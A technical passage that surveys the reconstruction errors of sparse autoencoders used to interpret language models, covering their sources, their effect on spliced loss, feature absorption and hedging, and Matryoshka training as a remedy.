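The last source of error, introduced error, comes from latents with slightly wrong directions or coefficients. To see how the sources relate to the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, the researchers built artificial activations from known components. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so the true features were the SAE's own latents. They then deleted latents to imitate a smaller dictionary, added noise to the input to imitate dense components, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of dense components had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. From this they concluded that the linear error is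 mostly missing features and dense components, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE.

However, the method gave wrong estimates for artificial activations built from random directions, even without noise. So the conclusion holds only if a model's real features resemble the latents that SAEs find, which is part of what researchers want to establish.

### Features too rare for the dictionary

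The best-supported explanation for a large part of the error is that language models represent more features than any dictionary can hold. SAEs are trained to reduce average error, and a latent for a feature that appears once in ten million tokens seldom reduces it enough to be learned. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred in the training text predicted whether a Claude 3 Sonnet SAE had a latent for it. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the SAE with 34 million latents represented only about 60% of them.

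If rarity is the problem, an SAE trained on a narrow subject should do better on that subject, since the subject's features are no longer rare. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this with medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. At the same L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. The medical SAEs' error was also harder to predict with a linear function of the activation, which suggests they had learned features the general SAEs lacked.

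The latents fit this account. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and loss of taste. The examples from a Gemma Scope SAE on the same text included latents for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

Some of the improvement may be due to the dataset. The training text was mostly exam questions in a uniform format, so it was more repetitive than ordinary medical writing. Training also used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text of the same kind for a test. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, so specialisation seems to reduce mainly the linear part.

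On this explanation, an SAE is most likely to lack latents for concepts that seldom appear in its training text, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour. Missing these concepts barely raises the overall FVU because they contribute so little to the average.

### Dense components

A dense component is present on most tokens, or spreads over so many directions that no short list of latents can describe it. The original evidence for such components is the constant in the scaling law. Engels and colleagues add further evidence by extrapolating the trend for Gemma 2 9B. The total FVU appears to level off above the nonlinear FVU, which would mean that some linear error remains even in extremely wide SAEs. A large enough dictionary should include the missing features, so this remaining error would have to be something else. The argument depends on the trends continuing well beyond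 the widest SAEs available.

They suggest giving SAEs a side channel, a few directions that are always available and do not count towards L0. The PC1 remedy is a side channel with one direction, and outside Qwen-2.5-7B it reduced the remaining error by at most 5%. If dense components explain much of the error in the other models, those components must occupy many directions.

Transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input, provide indirect support. McDougall and colleagues found that transcoders had a lower FVU at a given L0 when a linear map from input to output ran alongside the latents. Some of what those components compute is evidently easier to describe with a dense map than with a short list of latents. An SAE's input and output are the same vector, so a full linear map could just copy it. Any side channel added to an SAE therefore has to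 be too narrow to copy the whole vector.

There is also evidence that activations do not consist mainly of dense components. The linear test described above predicts an activation's squared length almost perfectly from the activation, as it would if the activation were a sum of many separate features.

### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Some features may need more than one direction. Earlier work by Engels and others found circular representations in Mistral and Llama, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so no single direction can describe it, but an SAE can approximate it with several latents that point to different places on the circle.

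If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, 7 latents evenly spaced around the circle give an average squared error of about 6.5% of the squared radius, and 14 give about 1.7%. With two latents active together, the SAE could reproduce every point exactly, but it would use two of the few latents that should be active at once. A shape with more dimensions, usually called a feature manifold, needs far more latents for the same accuracy.

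In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model an SAE as dividing a fixed number of latents among features to minimise total error. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the error on a feature falls as k^(−β) when it receives k latents. In the model, total error is lowest when each feature receives latents in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1+β).

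If β is larger than α, extra latents for a common feature soon stop being useful, and the number of features the SAE captures grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller than α, extra latents that describe the common manifolds more finely are always useful, and most new latents go to them. The number of features captured grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the width. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, and ignoring constant factors, a dictionary of a million latents would capture about 32,000 features.

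In this second case, even a very wide dictionary misses rare features, because latents that could have represented them instead refine the representation of common features. The gap would then result from both the rarity of some features and the curvature of others. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs.

Curvature explains the near-constant nonlinear error less well. Approximating a curve with straight directions does produce nonlinear error, but a wider dictionary should reduce that error because its latents are closer together. The error could look constant only if the manifolds have so many dimensions that additional latents barely help, or if the new latents represent something else. *Gemma Scope 2* still lists the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

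### The encoder and the limit on active latents

The error may also come from the SAE's simple encoder, which can pick the wrong latents from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit. This algorithm adds latents one at a time, choosing the one that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and then readjusting the coefficients. They limited it to the number of latents the original encoder had used on each token.

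The better encoder lowered the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A poor choice of latents therefore seems to cause little of the error, at least for this dictionary. The test does not show what would happen with a dictionary trained with a stronger encoder from the start, because this dictionary's directions had adapted to the simple encoder. Gradient pursuit can also miss the best code because it is a greedy method.

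The limit on active latents is a more plausible cause. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU fell as L0 rose but hardly changed with width. If a token has a hundred features and the SAE can activate only sixty latents, it must leave out the weakest forty features, even if the dictionary contains all of them. The SAE compares scores to choose which features to leave out, so the resulting error is nonlinear.

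Measurements on small models fit this account. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.149 outside the first principal component with 64 active latents. Doubling the number of active latents lowered it to 0.113, while doubling the width lowered it only to 0.131. In the public Pythia SAEs, Li found that the lowest score among the selected latents was 6% to 15% of the highest score on the same token. The best excluded latent typically scored just below that cut-off, so the excluded latents are weak but not negligible.

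To the extent that this explanation is right, the nonlinear error is a consequence of asking for a short list.

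## What does the error do to the model's output?

A missing part of the activation harms the model's predictions only if later layers would have used it. Researchers test for this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and measuring the model's prediction loss, called the spliced loss.

### Splicing an SAE into a model

Losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A loss of L means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L).

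*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released one SAE for each layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. The model's loss was about 3.3 unaltered and stayed below 3.6 with any one SAE in place. In the worst layer, the average probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 3.7% to 2.7%. A loss increase of 0.3 is substantial. It is roughly the gap on the Pile between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, though this comparison is loose because GPT-2 was tested on different text and uses different tokens.

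The damage also depends on where the SAE is placed. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently increased loss more than those on attention or feed-forward outputs, even though the FVUs were similar. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while each attention or feed-forward output is only one addition to it. An FVU of 0.15 in the residual stream would then affect much more of the model's information.

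### Why loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are

Loss recovered compares the SAE's loss increase with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros:

loss recovered = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Despite the 91% score, the average probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high because setting the residual stream to zero erases the results of all earlier layers, so even a poor reconstruction does far better. A milder baseline, such as replacing every activation with the mean activation, might have a loss of 6 instead of 13, and the same SAE would then score 75%.

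In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) write that good SAEs usually score between 80% and 99%, and note that a model with a score of 80% performs like a much smaller model. Readers can't convert a score that a paper reports into a loss increase unless the paper also gives the original model's loss and the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros.

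Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, based on training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers spend more computation on training it. One can therefore work out how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. Take an invented scaling curve:

L(C) = 1.7 + 0.3 · C^(−0.15)

Here C is the fraction of the original model's training compute, so the original model has C = 1 and a loss of 2. A spliced loss of 2.12 corresponds to about 10% of the compute. In the example above, the loss of 3 corresponds to about 0.006% of the compute, even though the loss recovered was 91%.

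Gao and colleagues found that, with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's spliced loss matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%. If replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss by 11, as in the example, the missing 1.8% would be an increase of about 0.2.

The compute scale is more informative, but it requires a scaling curve for the model in question, which outside researchers rarely have. It also doesn't show which abilities suffer. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably be somewhat worse at almost everything, while a spliced model with the same loss might do most things well and fail only on tasks that depend on something the SAE left out.

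The loss itself also ignores some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the spliced model gives that token the same probability as before but ranks the alternatives differently, the loss doesn't change. Many researchers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

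KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, p is the original model's probability for a token, and q is the spliced model's. The divergence is zero only if p equals q for every token.

### Tests on tasks

Anders and Bloom tested the GPT-2 SAEs on Lambada, a benchmark in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. On 1,000 passages, the unaltered model was right 26.6% of the time. Splicing in an SAE hardly reduced this accuracy at an early layer but reduced it appreciably at a late one. The SAEs at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower with the one at layer 11.

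The effect on a single passage was hard to predict. The same passage could become easier for the model with an SAE at one layer and harder with an SAE at another. In some cases, the model answered correctly only with the SAE in place. The SAE had lowered the probability of the correct word, but it had lowered the probabilities of the competing words more. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many answers change.

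Text length made a much larger difference. The SAEs were trained on texts of 128 tokens, and Anders and Bloom also ran them on texts of 1,024 tokens. Beyond position 128, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the spliced loss all rose sharply, especially in layers 1 to 4. Training on longer texts may fix this, but the result shows how narrow the range of inputs an SAE works well on can be. On long documents, these SAEs would have produced much worse codes than their published scores suggested.

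These tests used ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2 on inputs chosen to make the SAEs fail, and also found that reconstructions became less faithful in later layers.

### Why the size of the error does not determine its effect

Two errors of equal length can have very different effects if they point in different directions. To see how different, consider one logit, the raw score that a model gives to a candidate next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let g be the gradient of this logit, the vector of its rates of change with respect to each entry of the activation. Replacing x with x̂ subtracts the error e = x − x̂ from the activation. To first order, meaning for errors small enough that the later layers respond almost linearly, the logit changes by

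Δ ≈ −g·e = −‖g‖ ‖e‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the error. The change is zero if they are perpendicular and largest if they are parallel.

For an error in a random direction, the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is because the squared cosines between the error and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If one of the axes lies along g, its squared cosine is cos² θ. A random direction is equally likely to lie near any of the axes, so each squared cosine, including cos² θ, averages 1/d. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), so the worst-case error changes the logit √2304 = 48 times as much as a typical random error of the same length.

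Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics on one Gemma Scope SAE, gives an average activation length of 149 at layer 12, so an error a third as long would be about 50 long. If the gradient had a length of 0.05 (an invented figure), a random error would typically change the logit by about 0.05, and the worst-case error would change it by 2.5. Compared with a token whose logit stayed the same, the random error would make the token about 5% more or less likely, and the worst-case error would make it about 12 times more or less likely.

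Training an SAE only on squared error penalizes these two errors equally. Any guarantee based only on the length of the error has to cover the worst case, so it is usually far too pessimistic.

In trained SAEs, too, errors of the same length can affect the model's output differently. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and loss increase when they varied the width of TopK SAEs at a fixed L0. But the relation changed with the rule for selecting active latents. At the same squared error, splicing in a TopK SAE's reconstruction gave a lower loss than splicing in one from another type of SAE. The relation also no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. A researcher can therefore use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to predict the loss increase within one family of SAEs, but not across families.

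End-to-end SAEs show an even larger gap between the size of the error and its effect on the output. They are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs instead of the squared error alone. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, describe them as having a large reconstruction error but a small effect on the output. To investigate, they moved layer-6 activations by increasing distances in the direction of the SAE's error. The output hardly changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two activations from different texts are about 82 apart on average.

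An SAE whose error has little effect on the output does not necessarily have better latents. Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs influenced the output no more than those of ordinary SAEs. In a longer post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) suggests that end-to-end training may exploit parts of activation space that real activations rarely occupy.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, lowered the spliced loss by briefly training a finished SAE further. In a side experiment, he left the SAE unchanged and trained a small correction to its output, which gave about 60% of the same improvement. The correction is applied after the SAE has chosen its latents, so it doesn't change the code for a given activation. The spliced loss can therefore improve a good deal without changing the list of active latents that a researcher reads.

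The first-order calculation can be less reliable for larger errors. Lee's post reports that small changes at layer 6 of GPT-2 caused proportional changes in the activations at the end of the model, as the calculation assumes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. They suspect that the model suppresses small errors to stop interference between features from building up, but say there may be a simpler explanation. Where there is a plateau, a gradient measured at the original activation can badly underestimate the effect of a larger error.

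### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

An SAE's errors can change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this with Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs on about 2 million tokens of text, and called the SAEs' errors "pathological". He replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

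Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions change the model's output more than random points equally far from the original activation. Reconstructions usually have a slightly smaller norm than the original activations, but shrinking the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation of a single token, so it can't be explained by errors reinforcing one another across tokens. For many tokens, the reconstruction changed the output about as much as a random point did, but for some the change was far larger.

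He took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and might be missing important parts of what the model represents. But he also said that random points might be a poor comparison. Activations do not spread evenly in all directions, and changes along the directions where they seldom vary may have little effect on the model's output.

For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length in the directions that affect the output. Suppose the model responds equally to half of all directions and ignores the rest. A random error has, on average, half of its squared length in the directions that affect the output. An error of the same length made of real features lies entirely in those directions, so its KL divergence is twice as large. The ratio would be 4.5 if the model responded to only 22% of the directions.

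Lee and Heimersheim tested this with more realistic random errors. They drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the direction of their difference. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a mixture of feature directions, so it resembles what an SAE might leave out more closely than a uniformly random vector does.

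Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed Gurnee's result for uniformly random errors. With the realistic errors, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE's reconstruction, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal. The results varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears with realistic errors, which is a little too strong.

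The choice of baseline had already caused a problem in earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel. They moved each activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction by itself made the output change more. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

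The reply weakens the claim that SAE errors have some special defect, at least in GPT-2. On average, they do about as much harm as a random mixture of features that has the same length. But the errors are still as large and as harmful as before, because only the baseline changed and the reconstruction's KL divergence is the same in both comparisons. The dispute also concerns averages, and because Gurnee found variation between tokens, a researcher can't use an average to determine how badly the SAE distorts the prediction on a particular prompt.

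Engels and colleagues tested the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They added one part back to the reconstruction, spliced the result into the model, and measured how much of the loss increase went away. For example, if a part makes up half of the error and contributes proportionately to the loss increase, restoring it should reduce an increase of 0.2 to about 0.1. Both parts contributed roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more.

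This result shows that the SAE's nonlinear error harms the model's predictions, at least in that layer. Widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 hardly reduces the nonlinear error there, so it would also leave much of the harm in place. The result does not settle whether SAE errors are worse than random ones, since both parts of the error could be equally harmful.

### Replacing several layers at once

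Many interpretability questions concern how latents in one layer affect latents in another, so researchers would like to splice in SAEs at several layers at once. How the errors combine depends on their directions. Suppose each of five SAEs alone causes a KL divergence of 0.1. If their effects on the output are independent, the divergences add up to roughly 0.5. If all five push the output in the same direction, the combined effect is five times as large as each one alone. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the effect's size, so it would be about 5² × 0.1 = 2.5.

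This estimate leaves out the effect on later SAEs, which receive inputs unlike their training data once an earlier layer's activations have changed. Anders and Bloom replaced one layer's activations in GPT-2 and then reconstructed those of the layers after it. Most replacements increased both the error and the number of active latents in later SAEs. The SAE at layer 9 did worse no matter which earlier layer they had replaced.

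*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a loss of 3.55 with three SAEs in place, almost 10 with five and 7.83 with seven. With seven, the correct token has an average probability of about 0.04%, so the model has almost stopped working as a language model. The combined damage did not grow steadily with the number of SAEs, which makes it hard to predict from tests of one SAE at a time.

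The same paper describes a partial remedy. It keeps the SAEs fixed and trains small additions to the language model's weights so that the model works better with the SAEs in place. This reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the original model with one. But the adapted model is a different model, so someone who studies its latents would still have to show that the findings hold for the original.

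Transcoders have the same problem. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer and contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), replacing all of a model's feed-forward outputs with these reconstructions leaves its top prediction unchanged on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile. Circuit diagrams avoid this mismatch by adding the reconstruction error back at each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 feed-forward components of an image generator with transcoders, notes that small errors in each can add up to a visibly different image, so it evaluates the transcoders by the finished image as well as by their individual errors.

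Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied how language models handle stored memories by replacing model components with transcoders. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of tokens. The two percentages come from different models and transcoders, so the kind of text may explain only part of the gap. A replacement that works on one set of prompts may still fail on general text, so researchers have to test it on the prompts their conclusion is about.

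Errors do not always build up. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained adapters, similar to transcoders, to capture how a reasoning model differs from the model it was built from. Using adapters in only some layers always gave a smaller KL divergence than using them in all layers. This suggests that later adapters did not rely on cancelling earlier adapters' errors. The result depended on an extra training term that made adapter layers work with original layers. Without it, error in the internal activations stayed low, but KL divergence rose substantially for models with adapters in only some layers.

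## Can the reconstruction be accurate and the latents still misleading?

An SAE can reproduce every activation exactly and still have a latent that is inactive on many of the tokens its label describes. The best-studied cause is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property stays inactive on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and traced it to training SAEs for sparsity.

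### Absorption with zero reconstruction error

Suppose 30% of a model's tokens are computer code, with 5% in Python and 25% in other languages. The model represents "code" along a unit direction g and "Python" along a perpendicular unit direction s, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then g on non-Python code, g + s on Python, and zero elsewhere.

The obvious SAE has one latent per feature. The code latent is active on 30% of tokens and the Python latent on 5%, so the average is 0.35 active latents per token. But a different pair of latents works just as well:

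| Latent | Encoder direction | Dictionary direction |
|---|---|---|
| Code | g − s | g |
| Python | s | s + g |

On other code, the code latent's score is 1, the Python latent's score is 0, and the reconstruction is g. On Python, the code latent's score is 1 − 1 = 0, the Python latent's score is 1, and the reconstruction is s + g. Both reconstructions are exact. The code latent is now active on only 25% of tokens, so the average number of active latents per token falls to 0.30. Since neither SAE has any reconstruction error, training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty, which is the one with absorption.

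The code latent would still look trustworthy, because every token that activates it is code. But it is active on only 25 of every 30 code tokens (83%), and it misses all of the Python, so a researcher using it to check a document written entirely in Python would see no sign of code. The Python latent is misleading in another way, because setting it to zero removes "code" from the reconstruction as well as "Python".

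Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays exact for any amount of absorption δ between 0 and 1, with g − δs as the code latent's encoder direction and s + δg as the Python latent's dictionary direction. The average sum of the coefficients, which the L1 penalty is based on, is

0.25 + 0.05(2 − δ) = 0.35 − 0.05δ

so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Many SAEs keep their dictionary directions at unit length, which forces the Python coefficient up to √2 at full absorption. That reduces the total saving from 0.05 to about 0.03 but does not remove it.

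FVU and spliced loss can't detect any of this. The reconstruction equals the original activation with or without absorption, so the FVU is 0 and the spliced loss equals the original loss. With TopK, absorption can even improve the FVU, because it frees one of the k places on Python tokens for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that training finds such solutions. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the first absorbed the second, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. The pattern also appeared in a similar test with BatchTopK, a version of TopK in which k is an average over many tokens.

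Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent's coefficient on a typical token with both features was 0.22 instead of 1, and it was 0 when the general feature was somewhat weaker. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the coefficient on tokens with both was 0.67. Real features are unlikely to have fixed strengths or perfect hierarchies, so a weak coefficient may often indicate partial absorption rather than a weak feature.

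The latents in these examples are recognisable, but an SAE can also reach almost zero reconstruction loss without any of its directions matching a true feature. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using synthetic activations with known features.

### The first-letter experiments

Measuring how often a latent misses a property requires a list of true cases, which nobody has for a property such as deception. Chanin and colleagues therefore studied a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few worked examples and then a new word, and the model had to give that word's first letter. They recorded the residual stream activation at the new word.

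For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, and tested it on words it had not seen. They then compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. They tested all of the original *Gemma Scope* residual-stream SAEs for this model with 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

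None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but were often active on the wrong ones.

For example, one latent in layer 3 is active on most tokens that begin with S but misses "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the S latent's, but its coefficient on "short" is about five times the S latent's usual coefficient, so it adds a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction to the reconstruction.

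An intervention confirmed that the model uses this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. Setting it to zero had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from the latent.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

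Every SAE tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb part of a general property. A lower L0 increases the pressure to leave the general latent inactive. The rate also varied widely between letters, so the same SAE can have a reliable latent for one letter and an unreliable one for another.

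*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on SAEs with about 65,000 latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, a BatchTopK SAE had an absorption rate of 0.49, meaning that for about half of the words whose first letter was readable from the activation, the letter's own latents were inactive and another latent carried the information.

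That figure probably overstates the problem for most properties. Any latent for a particular word implies a first letter, so first letters offer unusually many opportunities for absorption. But the measure also misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

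### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents and so less absorption, but it has a different problem, feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent picks up part of the other.

Suppose the SAE in the code example has room for only one latent, which uses the same direction for its encoder and its dictionary entry. If it points exactly along g, it reconstructs other code perfectly but misses s on every Python token, which gives an average squared error of 0.05 × 1 = 0.050. Tilting the direction about 11 degrees towards s, to 0.98g + 0.19s, lowers the error to 0.040, because the reconstruction of Python improves by more than the reconstruction of other code deteriorates. But the latent is now slightly wrong on all code, because it adds a little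 "Python" to tokens that are not Python.

| Latents | Average squared error | Active latents per token | Share of code tokens with code latent active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, exactly along g | 0.050 | 0.30 | 100% |
| One, hedged | 0.040 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Two, separate | 0 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Two, with absorption | 0 | 0.30 | 83% |

With one latent, the hedged direction has a lower training loss and a lower FVU than the correct one. Absorption lowers the training loss when there are two latents, so neither width gives a clean code latent.

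Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found the same kind of mixture when they trained an SAE with one latent on two artificial features. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant vector included some of the missing feature. A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging only for features that were positively correlated but could each occur alone.

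To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. If the old latents had been hedging, their dictionary directions should lose some of what the new latents represent. Absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its dictionary direction, so it should not cause this loss.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. A single latent added to one SAE came to represent CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets.

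Hedging becomes less common as an SAE gets wider, while absorption becomes more common. Hedging reduces reconstruction error when a feature has no latent of its own, and a wider SAE has latents for more features. This also creates more opportunities for absorption, which reduces the number of active latents when both features have one. Since no practical dictionary has a latent for every feature, an SAE of any width can have both problems. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is one reason SAE latents often make worse detectors than simple probes.

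### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are the main remedy for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested sets and require each set to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m, up to the full width. This version uses BatchTopK, so it needs no separate sparsity penalty.

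In the code example, suppose the smallest set contains only the code latent. If the code latent is inactive on Python, the smallest set reconstructs nothing there, and its average squared error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. If the latent is active, the set recovers g and misses only s, so the error is 0.05. Absorption now increases reconstruction error, which it did not do before.

Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with five nested sets, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared them with ordinary SAEs trained on the same data:

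| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Someone choosing between these two SAEs by FVU would pick the one with ten times as much absorption. Both had similar spliced loss at higher L0. The Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on tests that remove one concept and check whether others remain, but they took about 50% longer to train.

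For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names, including "Lily".

The remedy makes hedging worse, because each inner set is a narrow SAE. In the code example, the smallest set can lower its error from 0.05 to 0.04 by tilting its only latent towards Python. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed giving the inner sets less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can roughly cancel with the right weight. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight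 of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

On Gemma 2 2B, they got good results by giving each set 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. SAEs trained this way beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including detecting concepts with a few latents. However, they could not fully explain why heavier weights on the inner sets worked better in a test of removing misleading correlations. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two effects for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run.

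Matryoshka training is now widely used. Google DeepMind used a version of it for Gemma Scope 2 because of evidence that it reduces absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*), and credits it with resolving certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2025). Decode Research released Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 4 in May 2026, which are hosted on Neuronpedia (2026).

The evidence of a benefit for *Gemma Scope 2* comes mainly from other SAEs. McDougall and colleagues report FVU, the increase in spliced loss, how often latents are active, and automated interpretability scores, but not absorption rates. They also say it is an open question whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one.

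### How often does a latent miss similar texts?

The first-letter test needs a property with known answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works without them. They collected 15 short texts that activated a latent, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 similar texts, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that activated it.

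They did not give the language model a description of the latent, because if the description were too broad, the test would not distinguish a bad label from an unreliable latent.

Their most detailed results are for a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so a clear label is poor evidence that a latent rarely fails to activate when it should.

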